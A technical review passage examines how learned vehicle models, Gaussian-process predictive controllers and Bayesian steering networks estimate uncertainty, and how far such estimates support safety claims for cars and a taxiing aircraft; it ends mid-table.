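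*Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) instead estimates grip after the drive. A car's motion generally reveals the maximum grip only when its tyres come close to that limit. The method therefore finds moments of high slip in recorded data, calculates the friction coefficient at each, and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a variance for every point along the route. Connected cars could share the resulting map to warn the next driver of an icy bend. In simulation, the method was more accurate than common estimators that work during the drive. It is still unclear whether its variances match the errors on real roads, where ice may melt before the next car arrives.

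## Predictive controllers that learn the errors of their vehicle model

Ojala's friction map uses a Gaussian process to estimate grip along a route after the drive. Engineers also use this statistical method inside the controller, where it learns how the car's real motion differs from a physics model's predictions. The Gaussian process gives a variance with each prediction, which the controller can convert into a distance to keep from the edge of the road. Less uncertainty therefore means a smaller safety margin. Whether the car is safer depends on how accurate the variance is and how the designer uses the extra room.

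### Predict, optimise, apply, repeat

Model predictive control chooses steering, throttle and brake commands by planning a short stretch ahead, many times a second. In each cycle, the controller measures the car's position, heading, forward and sideways speed, and yaw rate (how fast it turns about its vertical axis). A model of the car predicts how it would move under a candidate sequence of commands. An optimiser searches for the sequence that best meets an objective, such as staying close to a reference path, within constraints such as the maximum steering angle and the edges of the lane. The controller applies only the first command, then measures the state and plans again.

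This repetition corrects many errors. If the car drifts 2 cm wide, the next plan starts from the car's actual position. But replanning cannot help if the plan relied on more grip than the road has. If the model predicts that the car can slow down for a bend in 30 metres and it actually needs 35, the controller detects the error when the car is already going too fast.

### Why tyre forces are hard to predict

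Many controllers use a "bicycle" model, which merges the two wheels of each axle into one. In its simplest, linear form, the sideways force of a tyre grows in proportion to the slip angle, the angle between where the tyre points and where it travels. Near the grip limit, the real force levels off, so turning the wheel further adds almost no force. *Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization* (Song, 2026) compared a linear bicycle model with CarMaker, a detailed commercial vehicle simulator, in steady cornering at 25 m/s. The linear model predicted a yaw rate of 31 degrees per second, but the simulated car reached only about 14.

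Braking and cornering also share the same grip. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction*, use a standard formula for what remains:

maximum sideways force = √((μF_z)² − F_x²)

Here μ is the friction coefficient, F_z the load on the tyre and F_x the braking or driving force. Suppose the controller expects a total tyre force of 10 kilonewtons to be available and brakes with 6, which leaves 8 for cornering. If friction is 20% lower than expected, the total is 8 kilonewtons and the same braking leaves only 5.3 for cornering, a loss of 34%.

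Zhou and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a conventional path-tracking controller needed an estimate of the friction coefficient accurate to within about 2% when driving at the friction limit. Even the optical reference sensor in the Finnish grip study was accurate only to about 12% on dry asphalt.

### A physics model plus a learned error

One remedy is to keep the physics model and learn only its errors. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, write the next state of the car as

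next state = f(x, u) + B(g(x, u) + w)

where x is the current state, u the commands, f the physics model, g its unknown error and w random noise. The matrix B selects the parts of the state that the error affects directly. For a car, these are the two speeds and the yaw rate, since position and heading follow from them by geometry.

To get training data, the engineers drive the car, subtract each predicted state from the measured one and record the difference. A Gaussian process then treats g as a random draw from a distribution over functions. Its central ingredient is a kernel, a formula for how closely the errors at two inputs z and z′ should resemble each other. With a single input, the usual choice is

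k(z, z′) = s² exp(−(z − z′)² ÷ 2ℓ²)

where s is the error's typical size before any data arrive, and ℓ is the distance over which errors stay similar. For a new input z, the prediction has the following mean and variance:

mean = k_zᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(z, z) − k_zᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_z

The vector y lists the recorded errors, k_z holds the kernel values between z and each recorded input, K holds the kernel values between each pair of recorded inputs, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the recorded errors. The variance is s² with no recordings and falls as recordings are added near z.

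An invented example shows the effect of a single recording. Before any driving, the engineers expect the error in the model's sideways speed to have a standard deviation of 10 cm/s. The noise has a standard deviation of 3 cm/s, and the car records one error of 8 cm/s.

| Distance from the recorded input | Predicted error (cm/s) | Standard deviation (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.3ℓ | 7.0 | 4.0 |
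| 1ℓ | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| 2ℓ | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| 3ℓ | 0.1 | 10.0 |

Far from the data, the correction shrinks to zero and the controller uses the physics model alone, with its original uncertainty. The deviations in the table are epistemic, and the controller adds the aleatoric noise w separately.

The formula for the variance does not include the recorded errors y. If the car had recorded an error of 80 cm/s instead of 8, the right-hand column would be the same unless s, ℓ and σ were refitted. The variance therefore measures how close the car's current conditions are to those it has recorded, assuming those three numbers are right.

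### From variance to a margin

A Gaussian distribution has no outer limit, so no plan can keep the car on the road with complete certainty. The controller instead uses a chance constraint, which requires the predicted position to lie within the boundary with at least a chosen probability p. For one straight boundary, this means keeping the mean position at least this far inside it:

margin = Φ⁻¹(p) × standard deviation towards the boundary

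Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and for p = 95% it equals 1.645. If the deviation of the predicted position is 10 cm, the margin is about 16 cm. If learning cuts the deviation to 4 cm, the margin shrinks to about 7 cm. With p = 99.9% the multiplier is 3.09, and the margins are 31 cm and 12 cm.

The result depends heavily on how errors add up over a plan. Hewing and colleagues add variance from the learned error at every step and treat it as independent of the error at the step before. Song assumes that the same error persists throughout the plan. Suppose each of 25 steps shifts the car by an amount with a standard deviation of 1 cm. By the end of the plan, independent shifts give a standard deviation of 5 cm and a 95% margin of 8 cm, while a persistent error gives 25 cm and 41 cm. Song's assumption is more cautious, and it seems more realistic for something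 like a worn tyre, whose condition barely changes from one 20-millisecond step to the next.

The 95% also applies to each predicted step separately. It does not limit the probability of leaving the road during a trip, because the controller replans many times a second and most predicted steps never happen as planned. Relating the per-step probability to the trip probability in a safety argument requires measuring how often the car actually crosses the boundary.

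### The race-car experiments of 2017

In *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars* (2017), Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger of ETH Zurich tested the method first in simulation, on a miniature race car whose physical parameters differed from those in the controller's model by up to 15%. ("NMPC" stands for nonlinear model predictive control.) One lap with the uncorrected controller supplied 350 data points for the Gaussian process. The researchers then simulated 200 one-lap runs with random noise for each of four controllers. Constraint violation in the table is the average squared amount by which the car exceeded the track limits.

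| Controller | Lap time (s) | Prediction error | Constraint violation (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics model only | 9.55 | 1.20 | 65.11 |
| True parameters | 8.76 | 0.33 | 2.88 |
| Gaussian process, all data | 8.80 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Gaussian process, 10 points | 8.90 | 0.28 | 1.20 |

The learned correction brought lap times close to those of a controller that knew the true parameters and reduced violations by a factor of more than 50. The uncorrected controller did even worse than its row shows, because the row leaves out eight runs in which the car lost the track completely. The version that used all the data took 102 milliseconds on average to compute a plan, far too long for a 30-millisecond cycle. The last row shows a faster approximation, which summarises the data at ten points along the previous plan and took about 12 milliseconds.

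Eight losses in 200 runs is a rate of 4%. The paper reports no losses for the learned controllers, so by the rule of three their rate is below 1.5% per lap with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to the simulated car, track and noise.

The hardware test used remote-controlled cars, a 20-millisecond cycle and plans covering 0.6 seconds. Hewing and colleagues drove 20 laps with the physics model, trained the Gaussian process on 325 data points and drove 20 more. The average lap time fell by almost 7%, from 10.32 to 9.61 seconds, and the best lap from 9.65 to 9.27. The average prediction error fell from 0.73 to 0.33. The uncorrected car had a number of small collisions with the track boundaries, and the corrected one drove much more consistently. The paper does not report how many collisions occurred, so the test provides no failure rate.

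The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the better prediction from that of the safety margin, because the new controller had both and the old one had neither. Late commands may also explain some of the old controller's erratic driving, since it finished its calculations within 20 milliseconds only 76.3% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the new one.

Both race-car experiments set the margin to one standard deviation in the direction of greatest uncertainty, rather than using a 95% margin, and applied it only to the first 15 (in simulation) or 20 (on hardware) of 30 predicted steps. For a single straight boundary, this margin corresponds to a probability of about 84%. Under the general formula in the two papers, which covers errors in any direction, it guarantees only 39%. Hewing and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up strict guarantees to make the calculation fast enough.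 The experiments are good evidence that the method improves driving, but they did not test whether a stated probability holds.

### A full-size vehicle that learns as it drives

A Gaussian process trained on one track is of little use in conditions missing from its training data, and covering all conditions takes a lot of data. *SPLIT* (Li, Huang and Li, 2026) reduces the amount needed by assuming that the car's mass and dimensions stay constant and only the tyre forces drift. The learned error then depends on three inputs (front slip angle, rear slip angle and drive torque) instead of the five in earlier versions. With ten intervals per input, this would cut the number of combinations from 100,000 to 1,000.

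The method divides the range of physically reachable inputs into small cells and keeps up to ten informative recordings in each. A new measurement affects only its own cell, so an update takes less than 0.2 milliseconds and the car can learn continuously. After ten simulated laps, 60% of the cells contained data.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a real electric vehicle on a 579-metre concrete track. Over ten laps, the lap time fell from 60.12 seconds with the physics model to 55.72 seconds, and the peak sideways acceleration rose from 0.68 g to 0.80 g. The controller used the learned model only to predict more accurately. It kept the track limits fixed and used the variances only to weight the predictions from different cells.

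The more safety-relevant tests were three avoidance manoeuvres between cones: a double lane change at 14 m/s, a tighter swerve at 10 m/s, and an emergency manoeuvre that combined braking from 14 to 5 m/s with a lane change within 20 metres. The car hit cones in all three with the physics model and in none with the learned correction. For the last two manoeuvres, the correction was learned from less than 60 seconds of driving on the race track, so it also worked in situations the car had not practised.

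However, each controller drove each manoeuvre only once. Even if the three manoeuvres count as repeats of the same trial, three successes only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 63%. All the tests were on the same kind of uniform concrete surface. The model also keeps changing as the car drives, so a week after passing a test the car may be using a different version.

### Steering corrections under changed tyres and loads

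Song's controller adds a correction to the driver's steering to keep the car from spinning. It has so far run only in simulation, apart from a timing test on an automotive computer. It uses a diffusion model instead of a Gaussian process. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. Here the samples are plausible errors of the bicycle model at a given speed and steering angle. Song calculates their mean and standard deviation in advance and stores them in a table, so the car only has to look them up.

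The mean corrects the controller's target yaw rate. At 21.2 m/s and a steering angle of 4.4 degrees, the linear formula gives a target of 45.7 degrees per second, which the correction lowers to an achievable 16.5. The standard deviation sets a 95% margin on the stability limits.

Song measures success by peak side-slip, the largest angle between where the car points and where it travels. Anything above 6 degrees counts as a violation, and 15 degrees or more counts as a spin. Song tested robustness by simulating a saloon car with less tyre grip, an extra 280 kg, or both, without retraining the model. The table shows peak side-slip in degrees without and with the learned correction.

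| Condition | Double lane change | Sudden left-right steering | Braking in a bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.54 → 0.72 | 2.64 → 0.57 | 2.95 → 0.43 |
| Tyres with less grip | 2.92 → 1.09 | 3.55 → 0.92 | 3.30 → 0.64 |
| Extra load | 2.01 → 0.84 | 3.26 → 0.73 | 3.11 → 0.51 |
| Both | 3.05 → 1.35 | 3.38 → 1.17 | 4.07 → 0.81 |

The correction reduced side-slip by 53% to 85%. But side-slip stayed below 6 degrees in every case even without the correction. These runs therefore show that the correction increased the stability margin, but they include no case where it prevented a loss of control.

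In a sudden steering manoeuvre on a slippery road with a friction coefficient of about 0.3, three of the four simulated cars spun without the correction, while none exceeded 0.63 degrees with it. The training data included this manoeuvre on both slippery and dry roads, so the result is little evidence of how the correction would perform in unfamiliar situations. In a demanding slippery-road test with steering at rising frequency, two of the cars spun with or without the correction. Song attributes these spins to the manoeuvre, which requires more grip than the surface can supply, and excludes it from the totals.

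Song also tested the corrected mean and the uncertainty-based margin separately in simulation, which the race-car experiments had not done. With the margin alone, the saloon's side-slip in a slippery lane change got worse, from 7.9 to 14.5 degrees, because the controller's target yaw rate was still unattainable. The corrected mean alone prevented every spin in the scored manoeuvres. Adding the margin then improved some of the worst cases, for instance from 2.95 to 1.33 degrees for the compact car.

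### When the learned model also plays the car

In *CAPE*, Ali, Arrafi and colleagues (2026) compared three learned vehicle models under five controllers, using data from a simulated 1:43-scale race car. All three use a neural network to estimate the parameters of physics equations. The researchers trained the models on one track and tested them on another. The table gives lap times in seconds for the three predictive controllers under moderate noise and disturbances. The nominal controller uses the learned model as it is, the adaptive one adjusts some parameters while driving, and the robust one keeps extra distance from the track edge.

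| Controller | Deep Pacejka | Deep Dynamics | Enhanced Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 6.14 | Failed | 5.92 |
| Adaptive | Failed | 6.10 | 5.64 |
| Robust | 7.22 | 7.08 | 6.80 |

The researchers' own model, Enhanced Physics, was fastest with each of these controllers. Their headline comparison for the adaptive controller shows a larger gap, 5.82 seconds against 12.99 and 8.80, but those figures average over many noise levels and count every failed run as 15 seconds.

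The main comparison has a basic weakness as evidence for assurance, because the learned model served as both the controller's prediction model and the simulated car. Changing the model therefore also changed the car, and a controller can do well because its predictions match the simulated car almost perfectly, even if that car resembles no real one. These results cannot show how large the prediction errors would be on a road.

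### What a small variance does not cover

A chance constraint holds with its stated probability only if the errors follow the assumed distribution, and Song found that they often did not. Near the grip limit, errors are lopsided, because a saturated tyre can fall well short of the expected force but hardly exceed it. To cover 95% of the sampled errors, the margin had to be 1.75 standard deviations in the median case and up to 3.1 near the limit. The usual 1.645 was enough in only about a quarter of the combinations of speed and steering. With a standard deviation of 4 cm, the margin might need to be 12 cm instead of 7 cm.

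Even so, the simulated saloon never exceeded its rear-tyre limit in the scored manoeuvres, although it was permitted to do so 5% of the time, because the corrected mean kept it well away from that limit. An assurance case could cite this result for those manoeuvres, but could not claim that the margin itself keeps the car within the limit 95% of the time.

Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of predictions exceed the margin takes as few as 59 independent predictions, if all of them fall within it. However, collecting them near the grip limit on every kind of surface is difficult.

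A sudden change of friction is harder to deal with, because the variance may give no warning. Suppose a controller has learned on dry roads and the car then meets an icy patch in a familiar bend. Friction is not among the model's inputs, and the speed, slip angles and torque at that moment match thousands of recordings, so the variance is small.

At 20 m/s, a bend with a radius of 100 metres requires a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². A dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.9 can supply 8.8 m/s², but an icy patch with a coefficient of 0.3 can supply only 2.9 m/s². The shortfall pushes the car outwards by 7 cm in less than 0.4 seconds, which uses up the margin from the earlier example. The original 16 cm margin would have lasted less than 0.6 seconds. Neither margin was meant for such an event. The car needs an earlier warning, perhaps from a road-wetness classifier or a shared friction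 map.

Song's model pools errors from dry and slippery roads, so its error spread is too wide for dry roads and too narrow for slippery ones. Song prefers pooling to relying on a friction estimate because a wrong estimate at the grip limit would suddenly change the controller's constraints.

Finally, a designer who needs a smaller margin can let the car go faster. Li and colleagues' test vehicle did something similar with its better predictions. If the concrete could support 0.9 g in any direction, then by the grip formula a car cornering at 0.68 g could still brake at 0.59 g, while one cornering at 0.80 g could brake at only 0.41 g. The controller predicts the car's motion more accurately, but the car has less grip left for braking if something appears in the road. That trade is reasonable in a race but would be a poor one on a public road.

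This trade is not inevitable. In the miniature-car tests, the uncorrected controller reached higher top speeds but then had trouble braking for slow corners, while the cautious controller gained time by driving more consistently. A safety argument that relies on better predictions should therefore also specify how the car may use them, for instance by keeping the speed limits that applied before learning.

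### Bounds in place of probabilities

Robust control assumes a limit on the model's error and plans for the worst case within it. If the limit is correct, how errors are distributed within it doesn't matter. The usual objection is that such a controller is too cautious. Ali and colleagues' robust controller was about a second slower per lap than the successful runs of the other two predictive controllers, but it was the only one of the three to finish with every learned model. Its margin was almost entirely fixed in advance. It was at least 10 cm, on a track with 23 cm on either side of the centre line, and the running estimate of model error could add at most 7 mm. The controller also compensated for estimated disturbances, which may have contributed to its reliability.

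Song reports a case in which a constant worst-case margin performed worse than no margin. In dry-road manoeuvres with the saloon, the median peak side-slip was 3.03 degrees with the constant margin, 2.48 with no margin and 0.83 with the full learned method. The constant margin restricted the controller even in mild manoeuvres and left the unattainable yaw-rate target uncorrected.

Adaptive control estimates the uncertain quantity during the drive. Zhou and colleagues combine it with robust control and have tested the combination only in simulation. A planner calculates the path and speed 50 times a second, and a faster controller tracks the planned speed 200 times a second while estimating friction from wheel slip. A robust feedback term limits the speed error even while the friction estimate is still wrong. With friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.05, the speed error stayed within the designed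 limit of 0.05 m/s. The car also needed 24.4% less time than with a conservative baseline.

The method includes a monitor for sudden loss of grip. On a tyre with grip to spare, more slip produces more force. If the force stops rising as slip increases, the tyre is close to saturation and the estimator's equations no longer apply. The monitor then suspends learning and moves the friction estimate in steps towards the lowest value the designers allowed for, so that the planner's constraints tighten gradually. If each step closed a fifth of the gap, about a third of it would remain after five steps and a tenth after ten. Unlike the variance of a Gaussian process, the monitor responds to the actual forces on the car, but only once the tyre is already near its limit.

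The guarantee also covers only forward speed, not the car's position in its lane, and it holds only while the tyres stay below saturation. It assumes that the designers know the limits of friction and of all other disturbances. Wet ice can have a friction coefficient below 0.2, outside the range of the simulations. An assurance case built on this method would have to exclude such roads from the operating domain and show how the car recognises them in time. It would also need separate evidence that the planned speed is safe, because a car can follow its planned speed to within 0.05 m/s and still enter a bend too fast.

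## Steering from camera images in a simulated car and a taxiing aircraft

A network that steers directly from camera images has no physics model behind it, unlike a predictive controller with a learned correction, so its safety argument depends more on how well engineers can tell when its output is wrong. Between 2018 and 2020, a group at the University of Oxford estimated the probability that a steering network would keep a simulated car safe, and engineers at KBR, a contractor at NASA Research Park in California, calculated the probability that an aircraft taxiing by camera was close enough to the runway centreline.

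### From pixels to a steering angle

The Oxford group adapted PilotNet, a network from the chip maker NVIDIA. Its first layers slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns, such as the edge of the road. Later layers combine these patterns, and the last layer outputs a steering angle. Each connection has a weight, a number that training adjusts so that the outputs match recorded steering as closely as possible.

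In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) trained two versions of a steering model on images from the Udacity driving simulator. One version output the steering angle as a single number. The other divided the range from −25 to +25 degrees into 200 intervals and gave each a probability.

Predicting a single steering angle can be dangerous when there are two good options. Suppose a stationary car blocks the road and the driver could pass it on either side. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* that the angle minimising the expected squared error is the average of left and right, which steers straight into the obstacle. Predicting probabilities for separate intervals of steering angle keeps the two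 options distinct.

But these probabilities do not reliably show whether the network was trained on similar situations. A network trained only on motorways may give one steering angle a probability of 99% on a dirt track, because its fixed weights produce some answer for any image.

### Replacing each weight with a distribution

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Training starts from a prior distribution p(w) and updates it with the data D by Bayes' rule:

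p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) × p(w)

Weights that reproduce the recorded steering well gain probability. To steer, the computer draws T sets of weights from the updated distribution, runs the image x through each resulting network and averages the predictions for the angle y:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) × Σ p(y | x, w_t)

All the probable sets of weights should give similar angles on a familiar road, because they all fit similar training images. They may disagree on a dirt track, because the training data had no images like it. The spread of their outputs is therefore an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

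Nobody can calculate the updated distribution exactly for a network of this size, so the 2019 study compared three approximations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats a set of weights as the position of a particle in a landscape where more probable weights lie lower, simulates the particle's motion and collects samples along the way. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and gets closer to the right answer as it collects more samples, but it is slow. Mean-field variational inference assumes that each weight follows an independent normal distribution and adjusts the means and variances to fit the updated distribution. This is faster but ignores dependence between weights. Monte Carlo dropout, one of the methods in the Finnish grip study, treats each pass through the partly switched-off network as a sample.

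Michelmore and colleagues applied all three methods only to the last few layers and kept the weights of the earlier layers fixed. If those earlier layers turn an image of a wet road into features typical of a dry one, every sampled network receives the same misleading features. The networks may then all output similar wrong steering angles, in which case the measured uncertainty will be low.

### Measuring the disagreement

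In 2018, the researchers ran each image through the network 128 times with dropout and calculated three measures from the version with intervals. The variation ratio is the share of passes that predict an angle other than the most common one. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. Mutual information is the part of predictive entropy that comes from disagreement between the passes. Bickford Smith and colleagues consider it an unreliable estimate of what a model would learn from more data.

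An invented example with four passes and only two options, left and right, shows how the measures differ. Entropy and mutual information are in bits.

| Probability of "left" in the four passes | Variation ratio | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 55%, 55%, 55%, 55% | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Entropy is almost the same in the last two rows. In the middle row, every sampled network gives the two directions nearly equal probability, perhaps because both are fine. In the bottom row, half the networks are nearly certain of one direction and half are nearly certain of the other, so half must be wrong about what the training drivers would have done.

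### Warnings before a crash

The 2018 network with intervals chose the correct interval for 67% of the test images and averaged between zero and one crash per lap. To test the uncertainty measures, the researchers labelled 200 images by hand. They called an angle unsafe if a straight line in that direction left the road within roughly three seconds of travel. Mutual information was the best indicator of unsafe angles. The probability that a random unsafe image had higher mutual information than a random safe one was 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The same probability for the variance of the single-number network was only 0.64.

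The researchers also recorded uncertainty while the car drove until it crashed. A threshold on mutual information flagged 73% of the crashes three seconds beforehand, but it also flagged 28% of the comparison moments from normal driving. The car travels 20 metres in three seconds at the test speed of about 15 mph. An alarm that went off at more than a quarter of ordinary moments would be of little use, and even these rates may overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the threshold from the same recordings.

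A later study in the same simulator suggests that much of the problem came from dropout. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) compared dropout with deep ensembles on 265 recorded failures caused by bad weather, darkness or deliberately flawed networks. A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The table shows their results averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure.

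| Method | Failures detected | Warnings that were correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |

The ensembles detected every failure in extreme conditions such as snow at night. In milder rain, fog and snow, the largest ensemble detected only 70% of failures three seconds ahead. Disagreement between networks seems to predict failures best when the scene looks least like the training data, and less well when the scene looks fairly normal but still causes an error.

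### The probability of a safe run

An alarm on one image does not show whether the car will get through a manoeuvre. The 2019 study therefore defined safety over a finite stretch of driving, called the horizon:

η = P(the car is in a safe state at every step from 0 to T)

On a roundabout, for example, the safe states are the positions between two boundaries. The researchers simulate the manoeuvre many times and estimate η as the share of safe runs.

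The researchers used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and trained the networks only on images of clear weather at noon. In one test, the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. With variational inference, the estimated probability of a safe run in unfamiliar conditions was 0.00 when the car did not react to uncertainty. It rose to 0.90 when the car slowed or braked in response to high uncertainty. In familiar conditions it was 1.00, and the car never stopped unnecessarily. However, the researchers had set the uncertainty thresholds after watching how uncertainty rose as the car approached the obstacle in earlier runs, so the test does not show that they would work for a crossing cyclist.

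Another test started about 10 metres before a roundabout and varied the weather and light. All the estimates have a margin of ±0.05, except the one without rain, for which the study gives no margin.

| Method | Estimated probability of a safe run |
|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.77 |
| Variational inference | 0.91 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, without rain | 0.87 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, with rain included | 0.58 |

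Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, in theory the most accurate method, did not produce the best driving. Michelmore and colleagues attribute this to its wide variance, which caused more runs to go outside the boundaries. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training conditions, so anyone who tested only in clear weather would have chosen it, but it failed badly in rain.

The dropout results also show how much the mix of scenarios matters. The fall from 0.87 to 0.58 is consistent with a third of the runs being rainy and all of those failing. If only 5% of runs were rainy, the same controller's estimate would be 0.83. Applying either estimate to a real city requires knowing how often it rains there.

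### How many runs are enough

Each simulated run is either safe or not. If the runs are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share of safe runs, η̂, is likely to be from the true probability:

P(|η̂ − η| > θ) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nθ²)

Here n is the number of runs and θ the largest acceptable error. Setting the right-hand side to γ, the acceptable chance of a larger error, and solving for n gives:

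n ≥ ln(2/γ) ÷ (2θ²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, θ is 0.01 and γ is 0.05. Dividing the natural logarithm of 40, 3.689, by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs. A margin of 0.05, like the one on the roundabout, takes only 738 runs. Making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs.

This bound holds whatever the true probability is, and it fixes the number of runs before the test begins, so many computers can share the work. But it needs many more runs than necessary when failures are rare. After 18,445 runs without a failure, Hoeffding's bound only puts the failure rate below 1%, while the rule of three puts it below 0.016%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing learned control policies, uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution and stays valid for rare failures. The usual normal approximation is not valid in that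 case. After a test with no failures, its interval has zero width, which would imply that the system never fails.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs further by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one drive in 1,000, and the car fails in a tenth of these cases, for an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A test of 10,000 ordinary drives would contain about one failure. If a pedestrian steps out in half of the simulated drives instead, the test would contain about 500 failures. Each counts as 0.002 of a failure, because pedestrians step out 500 times as often in the simulation, so the estimate is still 1 in 10,000. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds guarantees for a limited number of samples. The method still requires knowing how often pedestrians step out in real driving.

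A high probability of safety per manoeuvre can also leave a large risk over many manoeuvres. A car with a 99% chance of getting through each roundabout safely would have only a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them safely, if the outcomes are independent.

Hoeffding's bound also applies to the uncertainty measures. For a single image, the 2019 study estimates decision confidence, the probability that a sampled network's output is close to the chosen angle. With 128 samples, the margin of error is 0.12. More samples narrow the margin, but they don't correct the network's own distribution if it is wrong, for example on wet roads.

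*Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) calculates a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal safely, instead of estimating it from sampled runs. The method divides the possible states into small regions and works backwards from the goal, at each step finding the smallest probability of success from each region. For a simulated car on a zigzag course, all 100 sampled runs succeeded, while the average lower bound was 0.79. Training the controller to raise the bound increased it to 0.86. The calculation covers every starting point in a region, including those that sampling might miss. But it applies to a learned model of how the car moves, and the car's state is a short list of numbers, not a camera image.

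### A taxiing aircraft and its distance from the centreline

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, studied an unmanned aircraft with a more modular design. A deep network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the nose wheel's distance from the centreline and the error in heading. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer. Professional pilots helped set the reliability requirement that the aircraft stay within 2 metres of the centreline, which is stricter than the safety requirement that it not leave the runway.

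Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) began by studying the network alone. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, first presented in 2019, they modelled the network's error with a Gaussian process, the method that predictive controllers use to learn the errors of a vehicle model. Its inputs were features that the network had extracted from 600 simulated images. On other images from the same conditions, 68% of the errors fell within one predicted standard deviation and 91% within two. A normal distribution would give 68% and 95%, so large errors were somewhat more common than predicted. The predicted uncertainty rose in fog and in evening light, as it should. It was also high for the first 350 or so images of one drive in familiar conditions, and some of those errors exceeded even the wide predicted limits. The engineers suspect that their 600 images covered this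 part of the runway poorly.

Such an error model leads directly to a probability that the aircraft meets its requirement. If the network estimates an offset m and the remaining error is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, then

P(|true offset| < 2 m) = Φ((2 − m)/s) − Φ((−2 − m)/s)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table gives this probability for some invented values.

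| Estimated offset | s = 0.5 m | s = 0.25 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 97.7% | 99.997% |
| 1.8 m | 65.5% | 78.8% |
| 2.2 m | 34.5% | 21.2% |

Halving the uncertainty raises the probability in the first two rows but lowers it in the third, because it becomes clearer that the aircraft is outside the limit. The lower uncertainty is still an improvement because it helps the aircraft stop when it should.

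The value of s can shrink because the network improves or because the engineers know its error better. Suppose the network's error on a given stretch varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres and may also include a constant bias, which the engineers know only to within a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. Together these give s = √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. At an estimated offset of 1 metre, the probability is 97.7%. If more measurements reduce the uncertainty about the bias to 0.1 metres, the probability rises to 99.9% with the same network. If a better network instead reduces the random part to 0.1 metres but the uncertainty about the bias stays at 0.4 metres, the probability rises only to 99.2%.

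### Following the aircraft over time

A single image doesn't show what the aircraft was doing a moment earlier, so the 2020 study used a dynamic Bayesian network, a model that updates probabilities step by step. The model divides the true offset into nine intervals, seven of them within the 2-metre limit. At each step, it predicts the next interval from the previous offset, the neural network's estimates and the patterns seen in simulation. It then updates that prediction from the new image using 280 decision trees, because Gaussian processes were too slow for images. A separate detector flags unusual images, and the model gives them less weight.

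In a simplified example with two states, inside and outside the limit, the model gives a 95% probability to "inside". From one step to the next, an aircraft inside stays inside with 98% probability, and one outside returns with 30% probability. The predicted probability of "inside" at the next step is therefore 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30, or 94.6%. If the new image is four times as likely when the aircraft is outside as when it is inside, that probability falls to 81%. A second such image at the following step lowers it to 59%.

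The engineers decided that the claim of safe taxiing no longer holds when the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%. They chose this threshold by judgement, to balance the risk of leaving the runway against stopping too often. In this example, only the second image reaches it. The model also predicts six steps (2 seconds) ahead, a period based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the limit.

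In one test scenario, the model estimated with about 95% confidence that the aircraft was within 2 metres of the centreline. How often it detected real violations is more informative. The table compares the offset network's estimates with the model's for two versions of the network, A and B, which the industrial partners trained in different conditions. "Good positions accepted" is the share of positions within the limit that each method classified correctly.

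| Network and test conditions | Violations recognised: network → model | Good positions accepted: network → model |
|---|---|---|
| A, clear, 07:30 | 95% → 100% | 85% → 100% |
| A, clear, 10:15 | 87% → 100% | 83% → 100% |
| A, overcast, 07:30 | 85% → 100% | 87% → 100% |
| B, overcast, 12:15 | 1% → 99% | 100% → 80% |
| B, clear, 11:45 | 20% → 80% | 100% → 98% |

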